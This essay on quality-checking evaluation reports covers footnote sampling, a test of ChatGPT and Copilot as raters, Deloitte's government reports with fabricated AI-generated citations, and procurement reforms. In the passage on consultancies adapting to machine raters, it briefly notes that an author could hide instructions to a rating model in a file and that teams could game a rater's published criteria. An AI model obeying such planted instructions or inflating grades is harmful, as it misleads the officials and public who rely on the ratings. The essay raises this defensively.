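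The averaging can leave a report's grade unchanged even when a rater finds a serious problem. If the findings section had ten indicators, a "No" on one of them would lower the total by only 2.5 points, even if the reason was a false central finding. UNICEF's raters can adjust the total by hand, which helps. Stufflebeam's rule that some failures are enough to fail the whole evaluation is safer, and an agency could adopt it for fabricated evidence without changing anything else on the form.

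These grades are also starting to reach people who never see the report. UNFPA's AI tool, the Evaluation Assistant, answers staff questions from past evaluations. According to UNFPA, each reference in an answer carries the quality rating of the report it came from. Someone who sees "highly satisfactory" beside a sentence about cash transfers will naturally assume the sentence is reliable, although the rater may never have checked the evidence for it. The tool also links every citation to its source document, so a careful user can check the report.

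### How many footnotes to open

The simplest improvement is for the meta-evaluator to open some of the sources. In a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong. If a meta-evaluator picks 20 of them at random, the chance that the first is sound is 466/492. If it is, the chance that the second is also sound is 465/491, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives about a 33% chance of finding nothing wrong.

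| Footnotes opened | Chance of missing all 26 errors | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 50 | 6% | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 80 | under 1% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 492 | 0% | 41 hours |

Checking 20 of this report's footnotes would turn up no errors one time in three. Checking 50 is much more worthwhile, since it takes about half a day and would usually turn up two or three errors.

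A random check can easily miss errors when there are few of them. If only five of the 492 footnotes were wrong, a check of 50 would miss all five about 58% of the time. A clean sample is therefore evidence that the report isn't full of bad citations, but it doesn't show that there are none. If the course's future depends on three studies, the meta-evaluator should open all three and sample only from the rest.

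One bad footnote in a sample of 20 suggests an error rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from well under 1% to about 25%. So if the bad footnote cites a source that doesn't exist, the meta-evaluator should return the report and have the authors check every footnote at their own expense, because the error shows that nobody opened the source. A typing error in a page number wouldn't justify this.

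With two days and access to the files, a meta-evaluator of the job-training report could check more than its footnotes. They could check 50 citations on the first morning, recalculate the 58% and the 51% that afternoon, and spend the second day reading about ten transcripts and comparing them with the interview chapter. A sample this small could still miss the parents, but it could show whether the labels are fair. The lead evaluator would also know in advance that someone was going to check.

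### A test of machine raters

If people have time to rate only the text, a model might be able to do that for them. In *Can AI Evaluate Assessment?*, Green, Bao and colleagues tested this on a related kind of report. (Kyle Green is not the Green who criticised human oversight of algorithms.) American universities have their degree programmes report each year on what students are meant to learn, how the programme measures that learning and what it changes as a result. Rating these reports is called meta-assessment.

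The researchers wrote three versions of a made-up report for a degree in "Survival Studies". The strong version followed good practice. The moderate version had less precise learning outcomes, no column matching outcomes to measures, and vaguer plans for improvement. In the weak version, one "student" outcome was about the faculty, the table of measures was missing, and the plan for improvement was "We need to recruit better students".

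A human expert rated all three versions using a checklist and a rubric. The checklist had a pass or fail for each of three elements (learning outcomes, measurement and use of results), and the rubric rated seven more specific criteria from 1 to 4. The researchers then gave the same tasks to the free versions of ChatGPT-5 and Microsoft Copilot, five times each, starting a new chat every time. This produced 300 scores, because each system gave ten ratings to each of the three versions in each of its five runs.

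The systems gave the same score as the expert in 59% of cases. On the checklist, ChatGPT agreed with the expert 87% of the time and Copilot 89%. On the rubric, agreement fell to 44% for ChatGPT and 50% for Copilot.

Copilot agreed with the expert on eight of the nine checklist judgements (89%), but it passed every element in every run. The expert failed only one element, the weak report's use of results, and Copilot missed that fault each time. Any checker that passed everything would have scored the same, so the 89% is not evidence that Copilot can detect faults.

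A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance is what two raters would reach if each kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. The expert passed 8/9 of the elements and Copilot passed all of them, so the expected agreement is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0, or 89%. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. ChatGPT failed the bad element in one run out of five, and also failed two elements that the expert had passed, once each. Its kappa is about 0.18. Together, the two systems caught the bad element once in ten attempts.

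The rubric is more informative because the expert used the whole scale. These are the average scores across the seven criteria, calculated from the published figures.

| Version of the report | Human expert | ChatGPT-5 | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.86 | 3.37 | 3.74 |
| Moderate | 3.00 | 3.03 | 3.34 |
| Weak | 2.14 | 2.63 | 2.94 |

Both systems ranked the three versions correctly but scored them too close together, and both overrated the weak one. ChatGPT's average for the moderate version was almost identical to the expert's, but it matched the expert on only 10 of the 35 individual scores. Comparing only the averages would not have revealed this disagreement.

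Green and colleagues also read the reasons the systems gave for their scores, and found that these often differed from the expert's even when the scores matched. In one run, ChatGPT criticised two learning outcomes that weren't in any version of the report. Copilot gave the weak report full marks for interpreting its results, based on text from a different section. Both systems accepted an exit interview as a direct measure of learning because the report had labelled it "direct", and both often treated any mention of change as proof that the programme had acted on its data.

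The labels are a particular worry for evaluation reports, because a consultancy that writes "we triangulated the findings across sources" in every chapter might satisfy a machine rater whether or not it had. Green and colleagues point out that untrained people, such as new graduate assistants, also take labels at face value.

This was a small experiment with one invented report and one expert. The software dates from autumn 2025, and the researchers deliberately didn't adjust the prompts as a user might. Current models would very likely do better, and including examples of past ratings in the prompt may also help, as the researchers suggest. But with newer models too, anyone who tests a machine rater mostly on good reports will get a high agreement figure even if the rater can't recognise a bad one.

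### Other evidence on machine judgement

Models are similarly less accurate on hard distinctions than on easy ones when they assess journal articles. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, used a service on which biomedical experts recommend papers. Given only titles and abstracts, models could separate papers that at least three experts had recommended from papers that none had, with accuracy above 0.8. When they had to sort recommended papers into good, very good and excellent, accuracy fell below 0.5, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. The GEROS raters' task is closer to the second one, because most of the reports they see are adequate and they have to judge how adequate each one is.

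People disagree about quality too. Anghel (2025), in *AI and evaluating research quality*, had two people and two models rate 40 studies of educational programmes with a standard tool. Kappa for the overall rating ranged from −0.02 (no agreement) to 0.38 (fair agreement) across the pairs of raters. A second expert might therefore have disagreed with some of Green and colleagues' benchmark scores. The model that Klotzbücher and colleagues tested for The Unjournal avoided the extremes of the scale, much as the two systems did with the Survival Studies report.

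UNICEF could run a far better test than any of these. Its outside raters assessed 744 reports for 2020 to 2024, so UNICEF could give a model the same reports and compare the grades. But it would fall into the checklist trap if it reported only agreement, because a model that answered "meets the standards" every time would be right for 83% of the 2024 reports, and there are no recent Unsatisfactory reports for it to miss. UNICEF would also need to damage copies of some good reports, by swapping citations or deleting a theme, and check whether the model and the human raters detect the errors.

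### The case for machine raters

The best argument for machine raters is that the usual alternative is no rating. James Madison University, where most of Green's co-authors work, used to have trained teams rate about 120 reports a year, which took the assessment staff at least 1,000 hours, or more than eight hours a report. In 2023 the university switched to a short checklist, partly because quality had stopped improving and partly to free staff for other work. At eight hours each, rating the 847 evaluations that the Australian Treasury counted would take about 6,800 hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year.

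But evaluation budgets are shrinking. UNICEF's evaluation office lost more than a quarter of its resources for 2026 to 2029. UNFPA is extending its ratings to project evaluations this year, although its regional offices are already stretched. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, tested its own quality assessment on just 18 project evaluations, according to GCF IEU's *Highlights Report* (2025).

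A mediocre rater can find more faulty reports than a good one if it reads every report and the good one has time for only a few. Suppose human raters would catch 60% of the faulty reports they read but can read only a tenth of all reports. They would catch 6% of all the faulty reports. A model that reads every report and catches only 20% of the faulty ones would find more than three times as many. Someone then has to deal with the model's false alarms, which could easily use up the time saved, so an office should count those too.

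Speed may matter even more than coverage. GEROS raters start after the report is final, but a model could read a draft overnight, while the team can still fix it. A model with access to the 200 background files and the 60 transcripts, which the human raters never see, could also compare every citation with its source and list passages that none of the report's themes cover. The published tests of models as checkers were discouraging, but they used old models, and a person can verify each item on such a list in a few minutes.

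At a session recorded in gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *AI in Evaluation*, UNICEF staff presented an AI tool that already checks how well evaluation work deals with equity. They concluded that AI could improve consistency, which is plausible because a model doesn't get tired. But Copilot's checklist scores were also perfectly consistent, and consistency alone doesn't make scores accurate.

Green and colleagues suggest using AI mainly where an office expects reports to be good, and keeping people for the difficult parts. But the office would then need to know which reports are good before anyone has rated them. It would be safer to rely on the order of the scores, which is the one thing both systems got right. An office could have a model score all its reports, ignore the grades, and send the lowest third to human raters, along with a few chosen at random from the top. The random ones would show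 whether bad reports were getting high scores. This check matters because three versions of one report are thin evidence that the order can be trusted.

### When the same model writes and rates

UNFPA doesn't allow outside raters who have had any involvement with the programme or the evaluation team. By the same principle, a model that wrote part of a report shouldn't rate that report.

Suppose the consultancy's model left ten important points out of the interview chapter. A rater with unrelated weaknesses who finds 70% of such gaps would miss three. If the department uses the same model as a rater, it may well miss most of the ten again, because whatever led it to label an early departure "low commitment" is still there. It may also rate the chapter highly because the prose resembles its own. The department would have to measure how large these effects are with current models, for instance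 by comparing the model's scores for chapters it drafted with its scores for chapters that people wrote.

Different AI products may run on the same model. Green and colleagues note that Copilot often uses the same GPT models as ChatGPT, so a team that drafted with one and a rater who checked with the other might have used the same model without knowing it. Even models from different companies share much of their training text. The meta-evaluator can therefore also use the declaration of AI use to decide which model to avoid and which chapters most need a human reader.

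Consultancies will also adapt. UNICEF and UNFPA publish their criteria, so a team can ask a model to rate its draft and revise until the score is high. This is welcome when it leads the team to add a missing limitation, but less so when the team only adds the sentence that the rater responds to. A dishonest author could also hide instructions to the rating model in the file. An agency that relied on a machine rater should therefore keep some of its checks unpredictable. Opening a random sample of sources is a good check because a team can prepare for it only by getting the sources right.

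The rubric matters as much as the model that applies it. *Learning to Judge* (2026) observes that model raters work at scale but inherit the limitations of the rubrics they apply. If no indicator requires the rater to open a source, replacing a human rater with a model won't add that requirement.

Human raters aren't fully independent either. The agency whose reports they grade also pays them, and low grades embarrass it. When two agencies hire the same firm to grade their reports, anything its raters habitually overlook goes unnoticed in both sets of reports.

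### Who answers for the rating

If the job-training report receives a high grade and later proves false, the lead evaluator still answers for it. She can't use the grade to excuse the missing parents, because the rater never had the transcripts. The rating firm answers only for applying the form properly and for the accuracy of its comments.

The UN systems make it fairly practical to hold reviewers to account. UNICEF's assessments name the firm that did the rating. UNFPA can require its reviewers to explain their ratings and to reassess a section if the reasons are inconsistent, inaccurate or incomplete. A firm could presumably also lose its contract. If a model did the rating, the agency would have no one to question unless a named person had adopted the grade. Like the lead evaluator, that person would have to defend a fluent judgement without first-hand knowledge of how it was reached.

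The advice attached to the grade needs changing too. "Decision makers may use the evaluation with confidence" is too strong if nobody has checked the evidence behind the report. The firm could instead write that the report is clear and consistent, that the firm's raters opened 50 of the 492 sources and found no errors, and that they did not see the interviews. The labour department would then know what was still unchecked.

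The meta-evaluator also needs checking, and so does whoever checks the meta-evaluator, so in principle the chain never ends. In practice, each further check has to be worth its cost. Suppose one report in ten has a serious fault, each missed fault leads to a decision that wastes 200,000 euros, and each check costs 2,000 euros and finds half of the remaining faults. The first check saves 10,000 euros on average, the second 5,000 and the third 2,500. The fourth would save only 1,250, which is less than it costs.

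That calculation assumes that each checker is as likely as the last to find the remaining faults. If the second rater reads the same text with the same form and finds only one in twenty of them, the second check saves 500 euros but costs 2,000. The department would do better to stop after the first check and spend that money on someone who reads the transcripts.

An agency can also check its raters without adding another layer of review to every report. Once a year it could take an old report, replace ten of its citations with false ones, and send it to the rating firm along with the other reports. The firm would have to agree to this in its contract. If its raters found none of the ten, the agency would have little reason to rely on their other grades as a measure of the evidence.

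## Who has borne the consequences when such reports failed?

A false citation that gets past the raters will usually stay in the report, because few readers open the sources. In 2025, one reader of an Australian government report noticed a cited book that seemed too odd to be real. The consultancy that wrote the report eventually repaid about a fifth of its fee. The government released many of the letters about the case, so outsiders can see who knew what, who apologised and who paid.

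### An official review in Australia

On 23 December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, to review its Targeted Compliance Framework. This system automatically suspends people's welfare payments when they miss requirements such as job-search appointments. The department wanted to know whether the software complied with the law and the department's policies. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, ran to 237 pages and cost about A$440,000. The department published it on its website.

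This was an assurance review, not a programme evaluation, but it raises the same questions of responsibility because it judged a public programme against stated requirements and the client meant to act on the verdict.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in a Deloitte report for the Australian government and told the press, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story. The first error was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field.

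Emails and letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include the questions that a journalist then sent. Deloitte had cited two nonexistent books by Crawford on six pages, and an article by another scholar that also seemed not to exist. A fourth source, an article by Terry Carney, was real, but Deloitte had given the wrong title. Deloitte had used it to justify design principles for the software, whereas Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare.

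Rudge also found an invented quotation attributed to a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, with paragraph numbers and a misspelled name, according to an Australian Financial Review story that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The case was a leading challenge to "robodebt", an earlier scheme in which the government unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. Rudge considered the quotation worse than the false books because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law. He seems right, since an official could act on a misstated legal rule without looking at the reference list.

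### What the client had approved and what it learned later

The department knew that Deloitte would use AI for part of the work. In a letter of 2 September 2025, released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said it had given the client a proposal setting out the tools, risks and safeguards. The client had then agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool, hosted on the client's own systems, to analyse computer code.

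At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house assistant, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format the citations. The client hadn't approved either use. For the citations, staff gave the software a full source list, the draft footnotes and a style guide. The work looks clerical, which may be why nobody thought to ask permission. Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against the source material. The firm told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

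The client seems to have learned about the AI late, from a letter Deloitte addressed to another department. On 22 August, the day the story broke, Deloitte assured the client that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only", according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. The discovery of the invented quotation soon disproved that. In its letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, Deloitte claimed to have told the client the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, replied six days later that Deloitte had "at no point" done so. Deloitte corrected its claim on 12 September.

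Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report, and the firm told officials it had not used AI for that review. The department published the corrected version on 3 October. Deloitte had added a description of its AI use, but HRD reports that this covered only the approved tool for analysing code, not the tools that had damaged the citations.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to its web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025, since updated). The page does not list the corrections. Deloitte, which wrote the report, had called its September review comprehensive and independent, but the people in charge of that review worked for Deloitte.

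### The refund, the apology and the partner

Accounts of Deloitte's refund differ widely. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, from the Canadian news outlet The Independent, put it at US$290,000, roughly the whole fee. In her letter of 8 September, Rishniw demanded A$97,587.11, including sales tax. The Department of Finance told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to The Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Greens are a partisan source, but their figure matches the letter to the dollar, so Deloitte gave back about 22% of its fee.

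This sum was the final instalment under the contract, which Deloitte had earned by delivering a report that was supposed to meet professional quality standards. Nobody calculated what the errors had cost the department or the public. If the contract had tied half the fee to the final report, the same errors could have cost Deloitte about A$220,000. A commissioner largely decides the size of a later refund when it draws up the payment schedule, before anyone knows the quality of the report.

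Joanne Gorton, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia, apologised to the client on 14 October. In her letter, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier, the firm had said that a review took place but missed some errors. These accounts could both be true if the review was hasty. If staff checked properly and still missed the false books, a signatory can promise much less than people assume. It is more likely that they skimped on checking the books, since a library search would have exposed them, and in that case the signatory's promise could have been kept.

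By December, the partner responsible for the report was "retiring" from the firm, according to an unnamed source in *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), the blog Media Dragon's copy of an Australian Financial Review story. The newspaper did not name the partner. The head of the client department told senators she believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff, but she didn't know how many. These accounts don't show whether the partner approved the use of ChatGPT, failed to check the result, or took the blame for other people's decisions, as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

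The Department of Finance also asked every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year whether it had concerns about the firm's work. In December the department was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers, and the client said it might seek more money if Deloitte had. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers was under review too. Deloitte sells a great deal to the government, so losing that place would matter far more to it than A$97,587.

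### Whether the findings could stand without their sources

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its conclusions. In the corrected version of its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter companion document, the firm wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations. The department's spokesman, quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), also confirmed that the recommendations would not change, but declined to say whether the department thought AI had caused the errors.

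Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a methodology that was "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert", according to PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*. His best evidence is that, as he told reporters, Deloitte had in some places replaced a single invented source with five or more real ones. A writer who took a claim from a source can fix a bad citation by giving the source's proper title, so one who has to look for new sources probably made the claim first. Crawford and another legal scholar, Janina Boughey, also objected that replacement references did not clearly support the report's claims, according to BABL AI's *Deloitte Report for Canberra Questioned Over Suspected AI-Generated Quote*.

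But the academic literature was only one of Deloitte's sources. The original statement, published in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, also lists a technical examination of the software, internal documents, staff interviews and comparisons with other agencies. If the code suspends a payment that the law protects, that finding holds whether or not any academic has written about it. Rudge went further and argued that AI had done the core analysis. AI did assist with the code, with the client's consent. This is a good reason to test the code analysis, but false footnotes elsewhere don't show that the analysis was wrong.

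I think Rudge has the better argument about the legal passages, and Deloitte may well be right about the software. But if, as Deloitte says, removing a dozen sources changes none of the findings, then the findings never depended on those sources, which Rudge called "tokens of legitimacy", and readers who took them as evidence were misled.

To answer for its analysis, Deloitte would have had to identify what supported each finding after the corrections. Instead, it gave a general assurance that everything still stood. The firm sent the department a marked-up copy showing every change, but the email's subject line began "Not for distribution". Officials could see exactly what had changed, while welfare recipients and their advocates had to compare two long documents to find out.

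The recipients had a good deal at stake, because Deloitte had criticized the department in the report and had been unable to assure the government that the system complied with the law. The Greens said in a press release that the system had produced nearly 350,000 payment suspensions in the first quarter of 2025. They demanded a full refund and used the report's findings to argue for an end to the suspensions. If officials had dismissed the findings because of the false footnotes, the recipients, who had nothing to do with the report, would have suffered most from Deloitte's mistake.

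### Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar failure in Newfoundland and Labrador. In May 2025 the province published a 526-page health staffing plan by Deloitte that had cost nearly C$1.6 million. In November, The Independent found that the plan contained at least four citations to research papers that did not exist or appeared not to. Deloitte had cited one of them for the claim that paying nurses to stay costs less than recruiting new ones. Martha MacLeod, who was listed as a co-author of that paper, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it.

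This was more serious than a formatting error, because a health department could plausibly base its spending on that claim. The provincial government has defended the report by saying that its long-term value lies in a forecasting model that the false citations did not affect. That may be true of the model, but the advice on recruiting and keeping staff still needs evidence.

In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, an unnamed spokesperson called Deloitte "fully responsible for the quality of our work", stood by the recommendations and said staff had used AI only for a small number of citations. The firm did not answer questions about a refund. In March 2026 the province was still "reviewing options related to compensation", according to paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The contract, signed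 in 2023, had no terms on AI.

Chris Bruce, a resident, complained to the province's accounting regulator, which can suspend an accountant's licence. The regulator agreed to investigate but then found that it couldn't, because the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the regulator (Brake, 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). Deloitte LLP, the registered accounting firm, had taken no part in the work. Apart from a mark on the last page, the report carried only the name "Deloitte", so a reader would reasonably have assumed that the accountants' professional rules applied.

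The same article reports that government press officers asked Deloitte to approve their statement about the errors before sending it out. The department says it consulted the firm only to confirm the timeline of the review. Even so, the government was supposed to hold Deloitte to account, and the two were preparing a public response together. A commissioner that has already published and praised a report has its own reasons to play down the errors.

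In a second case in the province, the people who signed a report may not have made its errors. Journalists had found false references in the province's ten-year education plan, written by two academics, Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough. They replied that the government had probably introduced the errors after they submitted their draft. *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (Brake, 2026) reports that the education department later appeared to confirm this. Authors who cannot show what they delivered may have to answer for the client's mistakes. They can protect themselves by keeping a dated copy of their draft and requiring the client to get their approval for later changes.

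### Western Australia's second look at the same firm

In 2026, a Deloitte report for the government of Western Australia on merging some or all of three public universities was found to contain errors. Deloitte had declared that it used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, UA.News' summary of The Guardian's reporting, lists false references, two wrong totals and a link that still contained ChatGPT's tracking information.

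| Scenario | Costs listed (A$ million) | Correct total | Total in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two universities, high cost | 514 + 145 | 659 | 399 |
| Three universities, low cost | 396 + 116 | 512 | 823 |

Deloitte called the errors minor, and the government accepted that they had not changed the modelling or the final findings. But a minister who compared only the totals would have concluded that the cheap version of the three-way merger cost twice as much as the expensive version of the two-way merger. If the individual costs are right, the three-way version costs less. Anyone could have caught the mistakes in the totals by adding up the individual costs. Nobody has established that an AI model produced these totals, and people make such mistakes too.

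The state demanded back the entire A$166,000 fee and suspended Deloitte for three months from two lists of approved suppliers, which cover most of its government work there. Deloitte had not yet repaid the fee when the state announced the suspension, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. The penalty was much harsher than in the federal case, although this report cost less than half as much and Deloitte had declared that it used AI. The obvious difference is that Deloitte had already had one public warning. The government still plans to use data from the report to argue for reforming the universities, after examining the data more closely.

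### Reports without an outside client

When a public body writes its own report, there is no fee to return. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published the report with 26 wrong footnotes out of 492. Researchers outside the agency found the errors, and ENISA had to answer for them itself, so the main damage was to its reputation. South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy over fabricated references and announced that the officials responsible would face consequences. The withdrawal was itself a consequence, because officials would have to defend a new text from the beginning. The announcement is much weaker evidence, because the public can't know whether anyone was penalised unless the government reports who was and how.

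In 2026, false references also came to light in publications by EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture. GPTZero, which found several of them, sells a tool called Citation Check and has used the Australian case to advertise it. Anyone can check its findings by looking up the missing sources, but its commercial interest gives it a reason to choose famous targets and to publicise the reports that fail more than the ones that pass.

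Consultancies publish many papers to attract clients. These should be counted separately from commissioned reports because no client has paid for them. Nobody can demand a refund or withhold the next instalment, and the firm can quietly take the file down. Such a paper can still do harm if an evaluator cites it as evidence. In the job-training case, a consultancy's brochure on the future of warehouse work could easily be among the 200 background files.

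### Courts sanction the person who signed

Courts apply a stricter version of the signatory rule. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every written filing. Regardless of who or what wrote the draft, the signature certifies that the lawyer believes, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it.

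The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline in New York. One lawyer used ChatGPT for the research and got cases that did not exist. His colleague signed the filing without checking them. In 2023 the judge imposed a single fine of 5,000 dollars on the two lawyers and their firm, and made the lawyers write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. The colleague had never used ChatGPT for the case, but signing the filing was enough to make him responsible. The firm was also held responsible because Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations.

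Fines between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars have been common since then, but some penalties have been much harsher. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from a case and referred them to the state bar, because she thought fines and embarrassment had failed to stop lawyers from citing invented cases. A month earlier, the High Court in England had warned that lawyers who do this risk referral to their regulator or even contempt proceedings. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to prevent it.

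It is hard to tell whether the sanctions work. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with invented material from AI. By November 2025, a year ago, it had more than 500 entries. Sanctions have not stopped false citations, but there might have been many more without them. The growth may partly reflect that more people use AI each year and that opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases. Many entries also concern people representing themselves, who may never have heard of *Mata*. A fair test would compare the share of lawyers' filings with false citations before and after a court began to impose heavier penalties.

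Whatever the size of the fine, courts have an advantage over evaluation because the opposing lawyer has a client who benefits if a citation turns out to be false, and the judge can order the signatory to explain it in person. Nobody had a comparable role in the Australian review. The department wanted a finished report, the welfare recipients had no access to the draft, and Rudge was a volunteer. A commissioner could create a similar role by paying an outsider to look for errors, with a bonus for each serious one.

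### Which failures come to light

We know about all these cases only because somebody noticed the errors. In the federal Australian case and the health staffing case, neither the firm nor the client was the first to report them. The Department of Finance admitted that it had learned of Deloitte's errors from the media. Confidential reports are almost absent from the record because journalists cannot read them. Once Deloitte's errors were in the news, reporters also had good reason to check its other reports, so its frequent appearance here doesn't show that it makes more errors than its competitors.

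The known failures also mostly involve invented references. It is easy to prove that a cited book doesn't exist and to explain this in a headline, and the audits of medical journals show how common invented references have become. Bad reasoning is much harder to expose. Deloitte's misuse of Carney's article might have gone unnoticed if the title had been right. These cases don't show what would happen to a firm whose AI-assisted analysis was wrong but whose citations were all real.

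### What buyers have changed

Australia published model contract clauses on AI on 17 March 2025 (Australian Government Solicitor, *Legal update no. 327*, 2025), before the scandal but nearly three months after Deloitte started work. The government then changed its standard forms for hiring consultants, including those for the panel through which it had hired Deloitte. Under the new forms, released by the Department of Finance, an agency must decide at the start whether to allow AI. If it does, the consultant must describe how it plans to use AI, use only approved tools, check the quality of their output and keep detailed records.

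Deloitte's staff had already gone beyond what the client approved, so a requirement to use approved tools might not have stopped them, but it would have strengthened the client's position afterwards. In her letter, Rishniw relied on the report's poor quality and Deloitte's admission that it had broken its internal policy on telling clients about AI. Under the new terms, she could have pointed to a breach of contract. She could also have asked for the records and seen what the staff typed into ChatGPT, instead of depending on the firm's account.

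The government also planned a clause making contractors fully responsible for their services "regardless of whether generative AI is used", according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. In May 2026 the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing, still listed the update of the general government contracts as under way. The clause would be more useful against a supplier that blamed the software, which Deloitte did not try to do.

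Newfoundland and Labrador moved faster, changing its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the story about the health plan, and adding new forms in January. Bidders must now declare every intended or potential use of AI. The province may assess AI-related risks at any time before or after it awards the contract, with whatever tools it considers necessary, and suppliers must switch off AI functions on request. The responsible minister, Barry Petten, told paNOW that the province may also audit a supplier's use of AI. When the Canadian Press asked the other provinces in early 2026, Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such terms.

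The right to assess risk after the award is the most valuable of these changes, because staff often start using a tool for a new task halfway through a project. But the province needs people with the time and knowledge to use this right. If officials only run finished reports through an AI detector, they will learn little about whether the findings are sound. A declaration alone also achieves little, as the Western Australian report showed.

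According to the published summaries, the new terms make the supplier responsible for checking and do not require the buyer to open any sources before paying. The labour department could add a check of its own, for example by holding back 22% of the consultancy's 150,000-euro fee, the same share that Deloitte had to return, until an official had opened 50 citations and added up the main tables. The check would take about a day, and 33,000 euros would depend on the result. If the report failed, the department would still have the money and wouldn't need to ask for a refund.
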